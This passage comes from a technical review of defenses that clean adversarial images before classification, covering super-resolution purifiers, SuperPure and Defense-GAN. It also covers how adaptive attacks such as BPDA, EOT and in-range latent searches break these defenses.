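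Super-resolution provides most of the protection. The wavelet step adds less than a percentage point under Carlini–Wagner, but about 6 points under the larger FGSM attack and 11 under DI²-FGSM.

The rise from 0.8% to 96.0% under Carlini–Wagner makes the defense look stronger than it is. That attack keeps its changes as small as possible, so its images lie just past the point where the classifier's answer flips, and almost any disturbance may flip it back. DI²-FGSM and MDI²-FGSM search for changes that still work after the image is resized. The defense enlarges the image, so these attacks already account for part of it, even though nobody designed them against it. For an attacker with a budget of 16/255, 31.7% is therefore a fairer summary than 96.0%.

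The super-resolution defense still did better than the alternatives. Under the MDI²-FGSM attack, Inception-v3's accuracy was 1.3% with JPEG compression, 5.8% with random resizing and padding, and 21.9% with pixel deflection, which swaps pixels with their neighbours and then denoises the image.

Cleaning also lowers accuracy somewhat on images that have not been attacked. Mustafa and colleagues tested 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on attacks and defenses, without first removing those the model misclassified, and cleaning reduced Inception-v3's accuracy from 95.9% to 90.9%.

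Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a similar test with a budget of 8/255 and JPEG compression as an extra first step. With EDSR, Inception-v3 reached 69.6% under PGD, far below the 96.2% that Mustafa and colleagues had reported under the closely related I-FGSM at twice the budget. The two teams used different attack software and settings, and at least one of these must matter a great deal. The same cleaner protected other classifiers less well, leaving ResNet-50 with 46.4% under PGD and the compact MobileNet-V2 with 32.5%.

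### How much of the repair comes from the network?

Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies each pixel into a block of four identical ones. It requires no training on photographs and adds no detail. Mustafa and colleagues tried it on the competition images and called simple resizing "surprisingly effective". Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, it raised accuracy from 0.3% to 82.5%, about nine-tenths of the improvement from EDSR without the wavelet step, which reached 90.5%. It also did less damage to clean images, with an accuracy of 94.9% compared with 90.4% for EDSR.

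EDSR's advantage was larger against stronger attacks. Under FGSM with a budget of 10/255, it reached 69.8%, compared with 52.9% for nearest-neighbour enlargement. Under MDI²-FGSM, the figures were 26.1% and 16.1%.

The larger image size seems to be part of why the defense works. When Mustafa and colleagues enlarged attacked images by nearest-neighbour copying and then shrank them back, accuracy under Carlini–Wagner was 44.4%, compared with 82.5% when they left the images enlarged. An attack fits the classifier's filters at one scale. When the picture doubles in size, each filter covers a quarter as much of it, so the attack no longer fits. The classifier's last stage also averages its features over the whole picture, and a larger picture gives it more positions to average. Mustafa and colleagues give this averaging as one reason their method works.

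Enlarging an image too much lowers the classifier's accuracy. In a test on 500 images, doubling the size with EDSR gave 97.2% accuracy on clean images, tripling gave 79.0% and quadrupling gave 59.2%. Quadrupled images scored 58.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so the attack had almost no effect, but the classifier got about two in five images wrong with or without it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared EDSR with much smaller networks that they trained on the same photographs. The smallest, SESR-M2, has 10,600 parameters, roughly 4,000 times fewer than EDSR. The table shows accuracy under PGD. Every image in the defended columns also went through the JPEG and wavelet steps.

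| Classifier | No defense | Nearest-neighbour | SESR-M2 | EDSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 6.0% | 15.9% | 34.7% | 32.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 17.1% | 31.5% | 49.7% | 46.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 10.2% | 69.2% | 69.5% | 69.6% |

Learned enlargement makes almost no difference with Inception-v3, the classifier Mustafa and colleagues used for most of their comparisons, but it adds 15 to 19 points with the other two classifiers.

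A more accurate super-resolution network doesn't make the defense stronger. EDSR restores shrunken photographs more accurately than SESR-M2, but SESR-M2 protects two of the three classifiers slightly better. SESR-M2 also needs far less computation. By the team's count, enlarging one picture from 299 to 598 pixels a side takes 3.4 trillion multiply-and-add operations with EDSR and fewer than a billion with SESR-M2.

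### Do the cleaned images return to the manifold?

Mustafa and colleagues' main evidence that they do is the detector that labelled about 91% of the restored images as clean.

The detector was trained only on clean and attacked images, so it had to give restored images one of those two labels. If enlarging merely disrupts the trace that the detector learned to recognise in attacked images, it would label them "clean" by default. Mustafa and colleagues don't report a simple control for this, which would be to give the detector attacked images after nearest-neighbour enlargement. That method can't move images to a learned manifold, so if the detector called most of them clean too, the 91% would be weak evidence that super-resolution does.

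Passing the detector also doesn't guarantee a correct classification. Averaged over the nine attack settings in the main test, Inception-v3 classified about 83% of the cleaned images correctly. If the detector's test images came from these attacks in equal numbers, at least 8% of them passed as clean but were still misclassified. These images may lie on the manifold in the wrong place, or the detector may not locate the manifold accurately.

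The frequency analysis in the same paper fits the manifold explanation only loosely. Adversarial changes consist largely of fine, high-frequency patterns. EDSR removes most of this noise but leaves a sparse trace, and it adds high-frequency detail of its own, especially along the edges of objects. In the worked example, the restored picture has more high-frequency detail than the clean original. Mustafa and colleagues name the added detail as the main reason the defense works. On that account, the network partly masks the attack with new detail rather than restoring the original image.

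EDSR's training goal is another reason for doubt. Many high-resolution patches shrink to the same small patch, and EDSR is trained to minimise the expected absolute error of its guess. The best guess is then the pixel-by-pixel median of the candidates, which may not be a natural texture even if every candidate is.

The evidence, including the comparison with SESR-M2, fits the explanation that changing the picture's scale disrupts attacks tailored to one scale, and that learned detail helps some classifiers recognise what is left. If the defense instead worked by finding the manifold, a network that restores photographs more accurately should protect better, which the comparison does not show.

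### Does the defense really need no training?

Users of the defense don't have to train anything, but only because others did the work beforehand. Lim and colleagues took eight days to train EDSR, the super-resolution network, on Titan X graphics cards. Mustafa and colleagues chose the enlargement factor by running FGSM and Carlini–Wagner attacks on 500 images and keeping the factor that did best, which is a small optimisation against known attacks.

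The training pictures came from DIV2K, a collection that Agustsson and Timofte (2017) introduced in *NTIRE 2017 Challenge on Single Image Super-Resolution*. They gathered 1,000 high-quality photographs of people, objects, cities, plants, animals and underwater scenes from dozens of websites. They set aside 800 for training, far fewer than the 50,000 digits used to train Defense-GAN's generator.

DIV2K has only 800 training photographs, but each is large, with about 2.8 million pixels. Together they contain some 2.2 billion pixels, about 36 times as many as all 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-100. Lim and colleagues trained on small patches, 48 pixels wide in the shrunken copies. At half size, the photographs yield about 240,000 such patches without overlap, and flipping and rotating them produces more.

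Patches are enough to train the super-resolution network because enlarging an image is mostly a local task. A network that learned about edges from photos of buildings can sharpen the edge of a leaf. A GAN has to reproduce the whole object, so it needs training images of that kind of object. This difference is the strongest argument for the super-resolution defense when data is scarce, since a network already trained on other images needs no labels and no images of the new classes.

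Like any pretrained model, a super-resolution network works well only on pictures that resemble its training pictures. DIV2K photographs are sharp and have little noise, and a 48-pixel-wide patch shows only a small piece of a scene. A CIFAR picture fits a whole animal into 32 pixels, so a network trained on DIV2K may add the wrong detail to it. Training on the target pictures would avoid this mismatch but requires enough of them. Goldblum and colleagues trained their super-resolution network on CIFAR-100 and still found the defense ineffective in few-shot learning.

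### Attacking the enlarger

A super-resolution network is itself a neural network, and small changes to its input can have large effects. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*. Instead of raising a classifier's loss, their attack changes the small image X₀ into an image X that makes the enlarged result as different as possible:

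$$\max_X \; \| f(X) - f(X_0) \|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|X - X_0\|_\infty \le \alpha$$

Here f is the super-resolution network and α the budget. The attack follows the gradient of this difference for 50 steps.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio measures the damage in decibels. A higher number means two images are more alike, and images that score above 30 usually look identical. With an attack budget of 8/255, the attacked inputs to EDSR stayed at 41.37 decibels, but the enlarged outputs fell to 17.05. On the 0-to-255 scale, these figures correspond to a typical error of about 2 in the input and 36 in the output. The outputs had visible fingerprint-like patterns.

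Bicubic interpolation, a standard formula that enlarges images without learning, was much more robust than every network in the study. Larger networks tended to be more vulnerable, and those trained with a GAN to produce sharp textures were the most vulnerable. The defense relies on the network's ability to invent detail, which also amplifies the attack.

Choi and colleagues could even steer what the enlarged image showed. In one test, they changed a small picture of a scorecard so that the enlarged version showed 89 instead of the original 87, and all 20 people they asked read it as 89.

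These tests enlarged images fourfold and measured image quality, without using a classifier. Mustafa and colleagues tested the full defense against an attacker who knew both the denoising step and EDSR. Using I-FGSM with a perturbation budget of 16/255, this attacker reduced Inception-v3's accuracy on the competition images to 30.7%. Accuracy was 90.1% when the attacker used the same method and budget but didn't know about the defense.

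An attacker can sometimes get through without knowing anything about the enlarger. In *Adversarial Images Against Super-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks for Free*, Rajabi, Abbasi and colleagues (2022) wanted to help people protect low-resolution photographs from unwanted face recognition, so for them an attack that survives super-resolution is a success. They reasoned that a good super-resolution network recreates the original large image, and should therefore recreate an attack that was part of it.

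They made FGSM attacks against the classifier ResNet-101 on full-size images, shrank the attacked images to half size, and enlarged them again with two networks that weren't used in the attack. At a perturbation budget of about 8/255, between 58% and 60% of the images still fooled the classifier. It had classified all of them correctly when they were shrunk and enlarged the same way without an attack.

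Attacks made directly on small images survived even better. Rajabi and colleagues computed them with a small ten-class network, then enlarged the images fourfold. About 96% of the enlarged images fooled ResNet-101, a much larger classifier trained on 1,000 classes, and about 89% did even with a perturbation budget under 3/255.

These experiments show that enlarging an image with a network the attacker has never seen doesn't reliably destroy an attack. The same attacks might not defeat Mustafa and colleagues' defense, though, since the experiments used neither EDSR nor a wavelet step. The fourfold enlargement alone may also have made the images harder to classify.

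### Using super-resolution against patches

An adversarial patch, such as a printed sticker on a road sign, covers only a small area, but the attacker can change the pixels inside it as much as the image format allows. *SuperPure* (Khalili, Park and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an alternative to plain super-resolution, reports that plain super-resolution often leaves patches partly intact and sometimes makes them sharper.

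SuperPure uses a super-resolution network to find the adversarial patch. It shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height, enlarges it again with the network, and compares the result with the original. The network can rebuild natural areas well because they are redundant, but shrinking destroys the fine, irregular detail that a patch depends on. In the team's measurements, the squared error was about seven times as large inside patches as elsewhere.

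SuperPure blacks out every pixel whose colour has changed by more than a set amount, and repeats the cycle until there is almost nothing new to remove. Defense-GAN uses the same kind of change to detect attacks, but it flags the whole image rather than individual pixels.

A version called SuperPure+ finishes by doubling the image's size and shrinking it back. This step counters patches that an attacker has split into many pieces, which change each pixel too little to cross the threshold. Against one such attack, ResNet-152 scored 0% with masking alone and 59% with the extra step. Against a single patch covering about 8% of the image, the full method raised accuracy from 4.4% to 70.6%.

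The extra step also raised the accuracy of five classifiers on clean images by 10 to 13 points. This is suspicious because enlarging and shrinking a picture adds no information about what it shows. The undefended images may have been in a form that suited the classifiers poorly. If so, part of SuperPure+'s lead over other defenses comes from fixing that problem rather than from removing patches.

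SuperPure also uses an enlarger that others had trained: Real-ESRGAN, trained on DIV2K and two other photograph collections. Khalili and colleagues chose it over a diffusion model because it is much faster. They tested the defense on ImageNet without training the enlarger on it. The defense can therefore work on images that its enlarger was not trained on, at least when the training images and the new ones are all ordinary photographs.

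When the team also gave the attacker full knowledge of the defense, accuracy against the same size of patch fell to 51.5%. With a simple shrink-and-enlarge defense that uses no network, it fell to 4.9%. Khalili and colleagues attribute the difference partly to operations that don't preserve gradients predictably. Defense-GAN's high white-box scores probably had a similar cause, so an attack that gets around those operations could reduce accuracy below 51.5%.

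## Can a GAN reproduce natural images well enough?

A super-resolution network passes most of the picture through, but Defense-GAN has to generate the whole picture from scratch. The new picture must be close to the original and still show the same kind of object. GANs manage this fairly well with handwritten digits. Published tests of Defense-GAN on varied photographs, such as those in CIFAR-10, went badly even with 50,000 training images. Newer generators can reproduce almost any photograph, but a generator that flexible can also reproduce much of an attacker's change.

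### Three ways to lose the picture

Let x be a clean image and $\hat z$ the code that the search returns. The distance between x and its reconstruction has two parts:

$$\|G(\hat z) - x\| = \underbrace{\min_z \|G(z) - x\|}_{\text{representation error } \eta} + \underbrace{\|G(\hat z) - x\| - \min_z \|G(z) - x\|}_{\text{search error}}$$

The representation error remains even if the search finds the best code, so only a different generator can reduce it. The search error is the extra distance from stopping at a worse code, and more restarts or a better starting point can reduce it.

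The third loss doesn't appear in the equation, because pixel distance doesn't measure whether two images show the same thing. For example, an image might show a fence of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, with pixel values of 0 and 1. If a generator draws the fence one pixel to the left, every pixel is wrong by 1, so the squared error is 1 per pixel. A flat grey patch has an error of only 0.25 per pixel, so Defense-GAN would pick the patch, although the shifted fence would be far more useful to a classifier.

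### How far real images lie from the range

Some of the best data on representation error come from compressed sensing, which reconstructs an image from a small number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its pixels. In *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) searched for the latent code whose image best matched the measurements. Defense-GAN's search is the special case where the measurements are the pixels themselves. Bora and colleagues proved that, with enough random measurements, the reconstruction error is very likely to be at most six times the representation error η, plus terms for noise and for an imperfect search. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) notes that if an image isn't in the generator's range, some error remains however many measurements there are.

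Bora and colleagues ran two experiments to find the largest source of error. In the first, they searched for images that the generator itself had produced, for which η is zero, and recovered them almost perfectly from few measurements. In the second, they gave the search complete test images that the generator had not seen in training. The average squared error per pixel was 0.005 for MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 0.020 for CelebA faces, with pixel values from −1 to 1. The digit generator was part of a variational autoencoder with a 20-number code, and the face generator was part of a GAN with a 100-number code. Because the search had worked on generated images, they attributed these errors to the generators' limited range. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the search works as well on real images as on generated ones.

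On the 0-to-255 scale, both figures correspond to a typical error of about 18. The attacks in the main Defense-GAN tests on digits had a budget of about 76, so the defense replaced the attack with a much smaller reconstruction error. For colour photographs the usual budget is 8, so a cleaner with an error of 18 changes the picture more than the attacker is allowed to. This comparison overstates the harm, because reconstruction errors, unlike the attacker's changes, are not chosen to fool the classifier. Still, it helps explain how the same method can succeed on digits and fail on photographs.

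These errors can change what a picture shows. In *Reducing the Representation Error of GAN Image Priors Using the Deep Decoder* (2020), a GAN trained on CelebA reconstructed some faces so poorly that they seemed to belong to other people. *Compressible Latent-Space Invertible Networks for Generative Model-Constrained Image Reconstruction* (2020) also reports significant representation error, even for images like those the generator was trained on, and warns that a realistic generator makes wrong reconstructions look plausible. Reconstructing the wrong face may do no harm in the CelebA gender test, but if a GAN turned a cat into a similar-looking dog, the classifier would mislabel it.

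A large η can also make cleaning unstable, meaning that it can enlarge a small difference between two pictures. In *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) consider two inputs that are ε apart and each within η of the range. Their projections can be up to 2η + ε apart. With a typical error of η = 18 and an attack of ε = 8, the projections could be 44 apart in the worst case, more than five times the attacker's change.

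### Is the generator at fault, or the search?

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, found that searching for an image's code becomes much harder with larger generators. They tested a 15-layer Progressive GAN, the type of generator Goldblum and colleagues used in their few-shot test. The 100 test images came from the GAN itself, so a perfect code existed for each one. Gradient descent on the code z recovered neither the codes nor the images accurately, although it works on 5-layer GANs. An encoder, a network trained to guess the code from the image, did only slightly better, and starting gradient descent from the encoder's guess didn't help much more.

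A poor reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that a picture is outside the generator's range. To separate the two explanations, Bau and colleagues split the generator into early layers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and a later part $G_f$:

$$G(z) = G_f\big(g_n(\cdots g_1(z))\big)$$

They then searched for the features r that enter $G_f$, starting from an encoder's guess and penalising large departures from what the early layers would produce. This search is easier, and G can't make any image that $G_f$ can't. On generated images, the new search was more than 99% accurate. On real photographs, large human figures and the parallel lines of fences disappeared from the reconstructions, so the generator itself was almost certainly at fault. However, a good reconstruction from $G_f$ doesn't show that the full generator could have made it.

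Bau and colleagues also compared the objects in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images, using a segmentation network to label every pixel with one of 336 object classes. A GAN trained on photographs of churches generated too few people, cars and fences. One trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, carpets and lamps. The GANs omitted these objects rather than drawing them badly, and filled the space with plausible background. When the team used the bedroom GAN to reconstruct a photograph of a dining table with a white tablecloth, it produced something like a bed with a white sheet. In a pre-processing defense, an error like this would give the classifier a clean-looking picture of the wrong object.

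### Why photographs are harder than digits

Handwritten digits vary in a few main ways, such as slant, stroke thickness and loop size. Photographs of dogs vary in breed, pose, lighting, camera angle and background, and each object in the background adds more variation. A short code can't easily represent all the variation in such photographs.

A counting argument from Bora and colleagues' proofs makes this more precise. Suppose the code has k numbers and a length of at most r, and moving it by one unit moves the image by at most L. Then at most

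$$\left(\frac{4Lr}{\delta}\right)^k$$

small balls of radius δ are enough to cover the generator's whole range. If 4Lr/δ is 1,000 and the code has 100 numbers, that makes $10^{300}$ balls. Now suppose that a set of photographs varies in 200 independent ways, with 100 noticeably different settings for each. There are $10^{400}$ such photographs, so almost all of them lie outside the range. A generator could compensate with a larger L, but its images would then change abruptly with small changes to the code, which would make the search harder. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) reports that searching a GAN's codes often gives blurred or unclear images, and suggests the low-dimensional code as a possible reason.

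A GAN can also leave out things that its code is large enough to represent, a failure called mode dropping. A mode is a cluster of similar images, such as church photographs with people in front. Bau and colleagues point out that GANs sometimes neglect a common class, such as people, more than a less common one, such as fountains, so rarity alone doesn't explain which modes disappear.

GAN training allows such omissions. In the original GAN's formula, the generator appears only in the term that scores its own images. It is penalised for drawing a person badly, but no term directly penalises it for failing to reproduce a particular photograph. The discriminator is supposed to detect that people are missing and push the generator towards drawing them, but *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) summarises theoretical work showing that discriminators of realistic size can't always detect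 such gaps. Some forms of GAN training also penalise implausible images much more heavily than missing ones.

*Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) disputes that the objective is the main cause of mode dropping. In its experiments, GANs trained without randomness showed almost no mode dropping, but they also overfitted, meaning they learned to reproduce their training images. Defense-GAN has to reproduce new photographs, so this result doesn't show that changing the training procedure would fix it.

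### Why good samples don't guarantee good reconstructions

People usually judge a GAN by looking at its samples, which show only what it can generate. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* distinguishes precision, the ability to generate plausible images, from recall, the ability to cover the full variety of the data. Defense-GAN needs both. A GAN that generates plausible images of only a few kinds of bedroom has high precision but low recall.

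The Fréchet Inception distance (FID), a standard score for generators, doesn't measure whether a GAN can reproduce a given photograph either. To compute it, researchers pass real and generated images through an image-recognition network and compare the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting features:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_g - \mu_r\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big)$$

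The subscripts g and r stand for generated and real images, and a lower score is better. The formula compares summaries of two whole collections, and computing it doesn't require searching for a code. A generator that could output only its 50,000 training images would have a perfect FID of zero against the training set, but Defense-GAN would use it to replace every new photograph with the training photograph whose pixels were most similar.

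Omitting an uncommon object may also barely change the averages. Bau and colleagues applied the same formula to the area each class of object covers, which makes omissions easier to see. On bedrooms, a variant of the Wasserstein GAN scored 428, Progressive GAN 85 and the newer StyleGAN 23. Two samples of real photographs differed by about 6. StyleGAN came close to the real distribution but still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

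A better test for a defense would be to reconstruct unattacked photographs that the GAN hasn't seen and check how many the classifier still gets right.

### Defense-GAN on CIFAR-10

Samangouei and colleagues didn't test Defense-GAN on CIFAR-10, but three other teams did. In the table, "no attack" means accuracy on the original images, without cleaning.

| Test | No attack | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, Defense-GAN |
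|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Ji, white-box, three attacks | 61.8–87.6% | 2.3–8.2% | 20.4–51.9% |
| Li and Ji, black-box FGSM, classifier C | 87.6% | 14.1% | 20.2% |
| Li and Ji, black-box FGSM, classifier D | 61.8% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Santhanam and Grnarova, five attacks | 78% | 6–45% | 35–47% |
| Wang and colleagues, gray-box Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0% | 20.8–20.9% |

Li and Ji ran the published Defense-GAN code with classifiers A, C and D. Accuracy averaged 41.0% under white-box attacks. As in the original tests on clothing, the defense did worse under black-box attacks, so the white-box figures overstate its robustness. With classifier D, black-box accuracy was 11.7%, close to random guessing among ten classes. These FGSM attacks used the original tests' budget of 0.3, which is very large for colour photographs. But the attacked images still held some usable information, since Defense-VAE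 reached 37.2% and 32.6% in the same two black-box tests.

The attacks that Santhanam and Grnarova used reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy less. Defense-GAN raised accuracy from 6% to 47% under PGD, but under another of the five attacks, accuracy was 45% both before and after cleaning. Their own method, which also favors reconstructions that the discriminator rates as real, scored 6 to 11 points higher than Defense-GAN on CIFAR-10. It changes only which of the generator's images the search picks, so representation error can't explain all of the accuracy that Defense-GAN loses.

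Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, give the clearest evidence that reconstruction is the problem. They used only images that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it, and that their own detector had flagged. The Carlini–Wagner attack makes small changes, so most of each image was intact. Defense-GAN restored the right label for about 92% of these images on MNIST but only 21% on CIFAR-10. Barring the classifier from repeating its wrong answer raised the CIFAR-10 figure only to between 33% and 38%.

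Defense-GAN's reconstructions on MNIST had a mean squared error of about 0.013, and the digits were mostly right. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues couldn't recognise the objects in the reconstructions they examined. Their own generator, which also receives the classifier's predicted class, reproduced clean digits accurately but had a high error on clean CIFAR-10 images.

This makes the reconstruction error useless for detecting attacks, because a large error no longer indicates an attack when clean images reconstruct as badly as attacked ones. Wang and colleagues score detectors on a scale where a perfect detector gets 0.2 and random guessing gets 0.02. A detector based on their generator's reconstruction error scored between 0.15 and 0.16 on MNIST, but between 0.018 and 0.025 on CIFAR-10.

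Part of the trouble on CIFAR-10 comes from the search. *Invert and Defend* (2019) started the search from an encoder's guess instead of random codes, and its reconstructions matched the originals' content better than Defense-GAN's did. None of these experiments measures how much of the error is η and how much comes from the search. The three tests also omit Defense-GAN's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, which would show the damage from reconstruction alone.

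### What a wider range costs

Generators have improved a great deal since Defense-GAN. StyleGAN turns z into an intermediate vector w, which controls the picture at every scale. But according to *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020), even the best w usually isn't enough to regenerate a given photograph. An extended space called W+, which allows a different vector for each scale, gives much better reconstructions.

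W+ is so flexible that the training data hardly limits which images it can represent. *Image2StyleGAN* (2019) took a StyleGAN trained only on human faces and found codes in this kind of space that reproduce cats, dogs, cars and paintings almost as well as faces. But these codes lie in parts of the space that training never covered. If the code for a car is gradually changed into the code for a face, the images in between are usually noise.

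Another way to widen the range is to discard the generator's early layers and search over the features that enter the later ones, much as Bau and colleagues did. *Generator Surgery for Compressed Sensing* (2021) found that this greatly reduces representation error, the largest part of the total error in its experiments.

Methods for finding codes, known as GAN inversion, have also improved. The survey *Image Inversion* (2025) reports that encoders are faster, while optimisation for each image is more accurate, and that recent work increasingly combines the two. According to *MambaStyle* (2025), early encoders lost accuracy by targeting simple latent spaces, while recent ones reconstruct images better by predicting StyleGAN's high-dimensional internal features.

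Most of this research aims at photo editing, where the goal is a perfect copy of the input, whereas a defense needs to copy everything except the attack. In the linear example, a larger subspace fits clean images better but keeps more of the attacker's change. Once the range contains every possible image, η is zero and the cleaner returns the attacked picture unchanged. A defender can look for a compromise by searching a wide space while penalising unusual codes, but a stronger penalty loses some of the accuracy gained from the wider space.

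*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) measured this trade-off on high-quality face photographs. The classifier had to detect eyeglasses, and the attacker knew about the cleaning step and had a perturbation budget of 16/255. Three of the cleaners used StyleGAN2, and the fourth was a large variational autoencoder.

| How the cleaner reconstructs the image | Clean images | Under attack |
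|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| StyleGAN2, encoder then optimisation | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| StyleGAN2, optimisation only | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| StyleGAN2, encoder only | 94.0% | 75.0% |

The cleaners that preserved clean images best gave little protection. Optimisation keeps adjusting the code until the output matches the input, including whatever the attacker added. The encoder estimates the code only once, which loses some real detail but removes more of the attack. All four figures under attack are upper limits, because the attack only approximated the gradient through the cleaner. The comparison used faces because these generators perform well on them, so the encoder's 94% on clean images may not carry over to images as varied as CIFAR-10's.

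## Do these defenses hold against an attacker who knows about them?

These defenses mostly fail against an attacker who knows about them. Defense-GAN kept accuracy on adversarial images of digits between 91.6% and 98.9% in its original white-box tests, but later attacks cut it to 55% in 2018 and 3% in 2019. The early attacks needed a gradient that the defense made useless, and the later ones used substitutes for it. Outside researchers have tested the super-resolution defense less, but it also loses most of its accuracy when the attacker knows the cleaning steps.

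### Why the early attacks failed

An attack such as PGD pushes each pixel in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. With a cleaner g in front of the classifier C, the attacker needs to know how each incoming pixel affects the loss after cleaning. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L(C(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u L(C(u), y)\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

where $J_g(x)$ is the table of derivatives that records how each cleaned pixel responds to each incoming pixel. If those derivatives are zero, wrong or enormous, the attack moves in a useless direction. The classifier then keeps its accuracy, even if a damaging change exists within the budget.

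Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner named this problem "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and they describe three causes. Some defenses include a step with no useful derivative. For example, if a defense rounds every pixel value to a multiple of 32, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, but a slightly larger one can shift it by 32. Other defenses make random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice doesn't apply to the next. Others run a long loop, in which the gradient can become extremely small or extremely large.

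Defense-GAN has such a loop, a search that usually takes 200 steps. A pixel's effect on an early step reaches the result only through all the later ones. If each step multiplied that effect by 0.95, less than one part in 25,000 would remain after 200 steps, while a factor of 1.05 would make it grow about 17,000-fold. In the super-resolution defense, the wavelet step is the obstacle. Mustafa and colleagues included it partly because it has no usable derivative.

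However, the images that fool the classifier still exist when the gradient is hidden, and are only harder to find by one method. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

They also list warning signs that an attack has failed for this reason. One is a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one, as happened with Defense-GAN. Another is an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image. Such an attack could turn a picture of a 7 into a 1, so accuracy should fall to zero. In the original Defense-GAN tests, the Carlini–Wagner attack had no such limit, yet it fooled the most vulnerable classifier only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. It is also suspicious if a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, if random guessing finds adversarial images that a gradient-based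 attack misses, or if allowing much larger changes barely helps.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a 2018 machine-learning conference, nearly all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers' attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. The two defenses that held up both used adversarial training.

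### Replacing the missing gradient

A good cleaner returns an image close to the one it received, so g(x) ≈ x. A function that returned its input unchanged would have a very simple derivative, since each output pixel would follow its own input pixel exactly. The attacker can therefore run the real cleaner going forward and treat it as that simple function when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x L(C(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_u L(C(u), y)\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

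The attacker cleans the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, uses that gradient to change the uncleaned image, and repeats. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Each step points in a slightly wrong direction, so the attack needs more steps, but it still makes progress. The attacker has to run the real cleaner at every step. Leaving the cleaner out of both the forward calculation and the gradient calculation made the attack useless against PixelDefend.

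When a defense makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Averaging ten draws per step was enough to reduce one such defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

PixelDefend's designers considered an attack on the whole system impractical because the gradient would have to pass through a long pixel-by-pixel calculation. BPDA got around this by using a replacement gradient, and cut accuracy under attack from the claimed 46% to 9%. The classifier scored 95% without an attack. Athalye and colleagues also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found that it added no robustness.

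### Adversarial images inside the generator's range

For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues first asked what would happen if its projection were perfect. A perfect projection leaves an image unchanged if the generator can already produce it. The attacker can therefore skip the defender's search and look directly for a latent code whose image is close to the original but fools the classifier:

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

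Here ℓ is small when the classifier misclassifies the image, and c sets the balance between the two goals. The gradient passes through the generator only once per step, so it neither vanishes nor explodes.

This search succeeded on every MNIST digit tested. The average change was about 2.1 in Euclidean distance, compared with 1.45 for the same classifier without a defense. A perfect Defense-GAN would therefore force the attacker to make changes only about 1.5 times as large.

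The result contradicts the idea that adversarial images lie off the natural-image manifold, if the generator's range approximates that manifold well. These images are in the range, and the classifier still mislabels them. Detection based on reconstruction error would also miss them.

These images didn't fool the real Defense-GAN because its search is imperfect. Even when the generator can produce an image exactly, the search usually ends at a slightly different one. That small shift can restore the correct classification, as with the Carlini–Wagner images in the super-resolution tests. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real defense with BPDA and reduced its accuracy to 55%, with changes of up to about 4.0 in Euclidean distance.

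Carlini later presented the remaining 55% as an open challenge, and Jalal and colleagues solved it in 2019. They kept the attack inside the generator's range but prepared it for the shift:

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ L\left(C\left(G(z) + \sigma \frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\right), y\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z) - x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051$$

Here τ is random noise, σ is the size of the shift, and the limit corresponds to the same distance of about 4.0. At each step, the attack averages the loss over 100 random shifts. It produces an image that the classifier still gets wrong after most small shifts, so the exact point where the defender's search stops no longer matters.

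This attack reduced accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images to 3% when the defense used Athalye and colleagues' settings of 20,000 search steps and 20 starts. The result varies more from run to run with the original settings of 200 steps and 10 starts. Jalal and colleagues therefore tried six larger values of σ for each image, and accuracy fell to 5%, so the imperfect search had protected the defense only from attackers who hadn't allowed for it.

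A distance of 4.0 allows the attacker large changes. Jalal and colleagues mainly used a limit of 1.5 to test their own defense, and neither team reports Defense-GAN's accuracy at that distance. But the original tests allowed each pixel to change by 0.3, which can add up to a distance of 8.4, so the attack stayed well within the range of changes that Defense-GAN had supposedly withstood.

### When the attack is too weak

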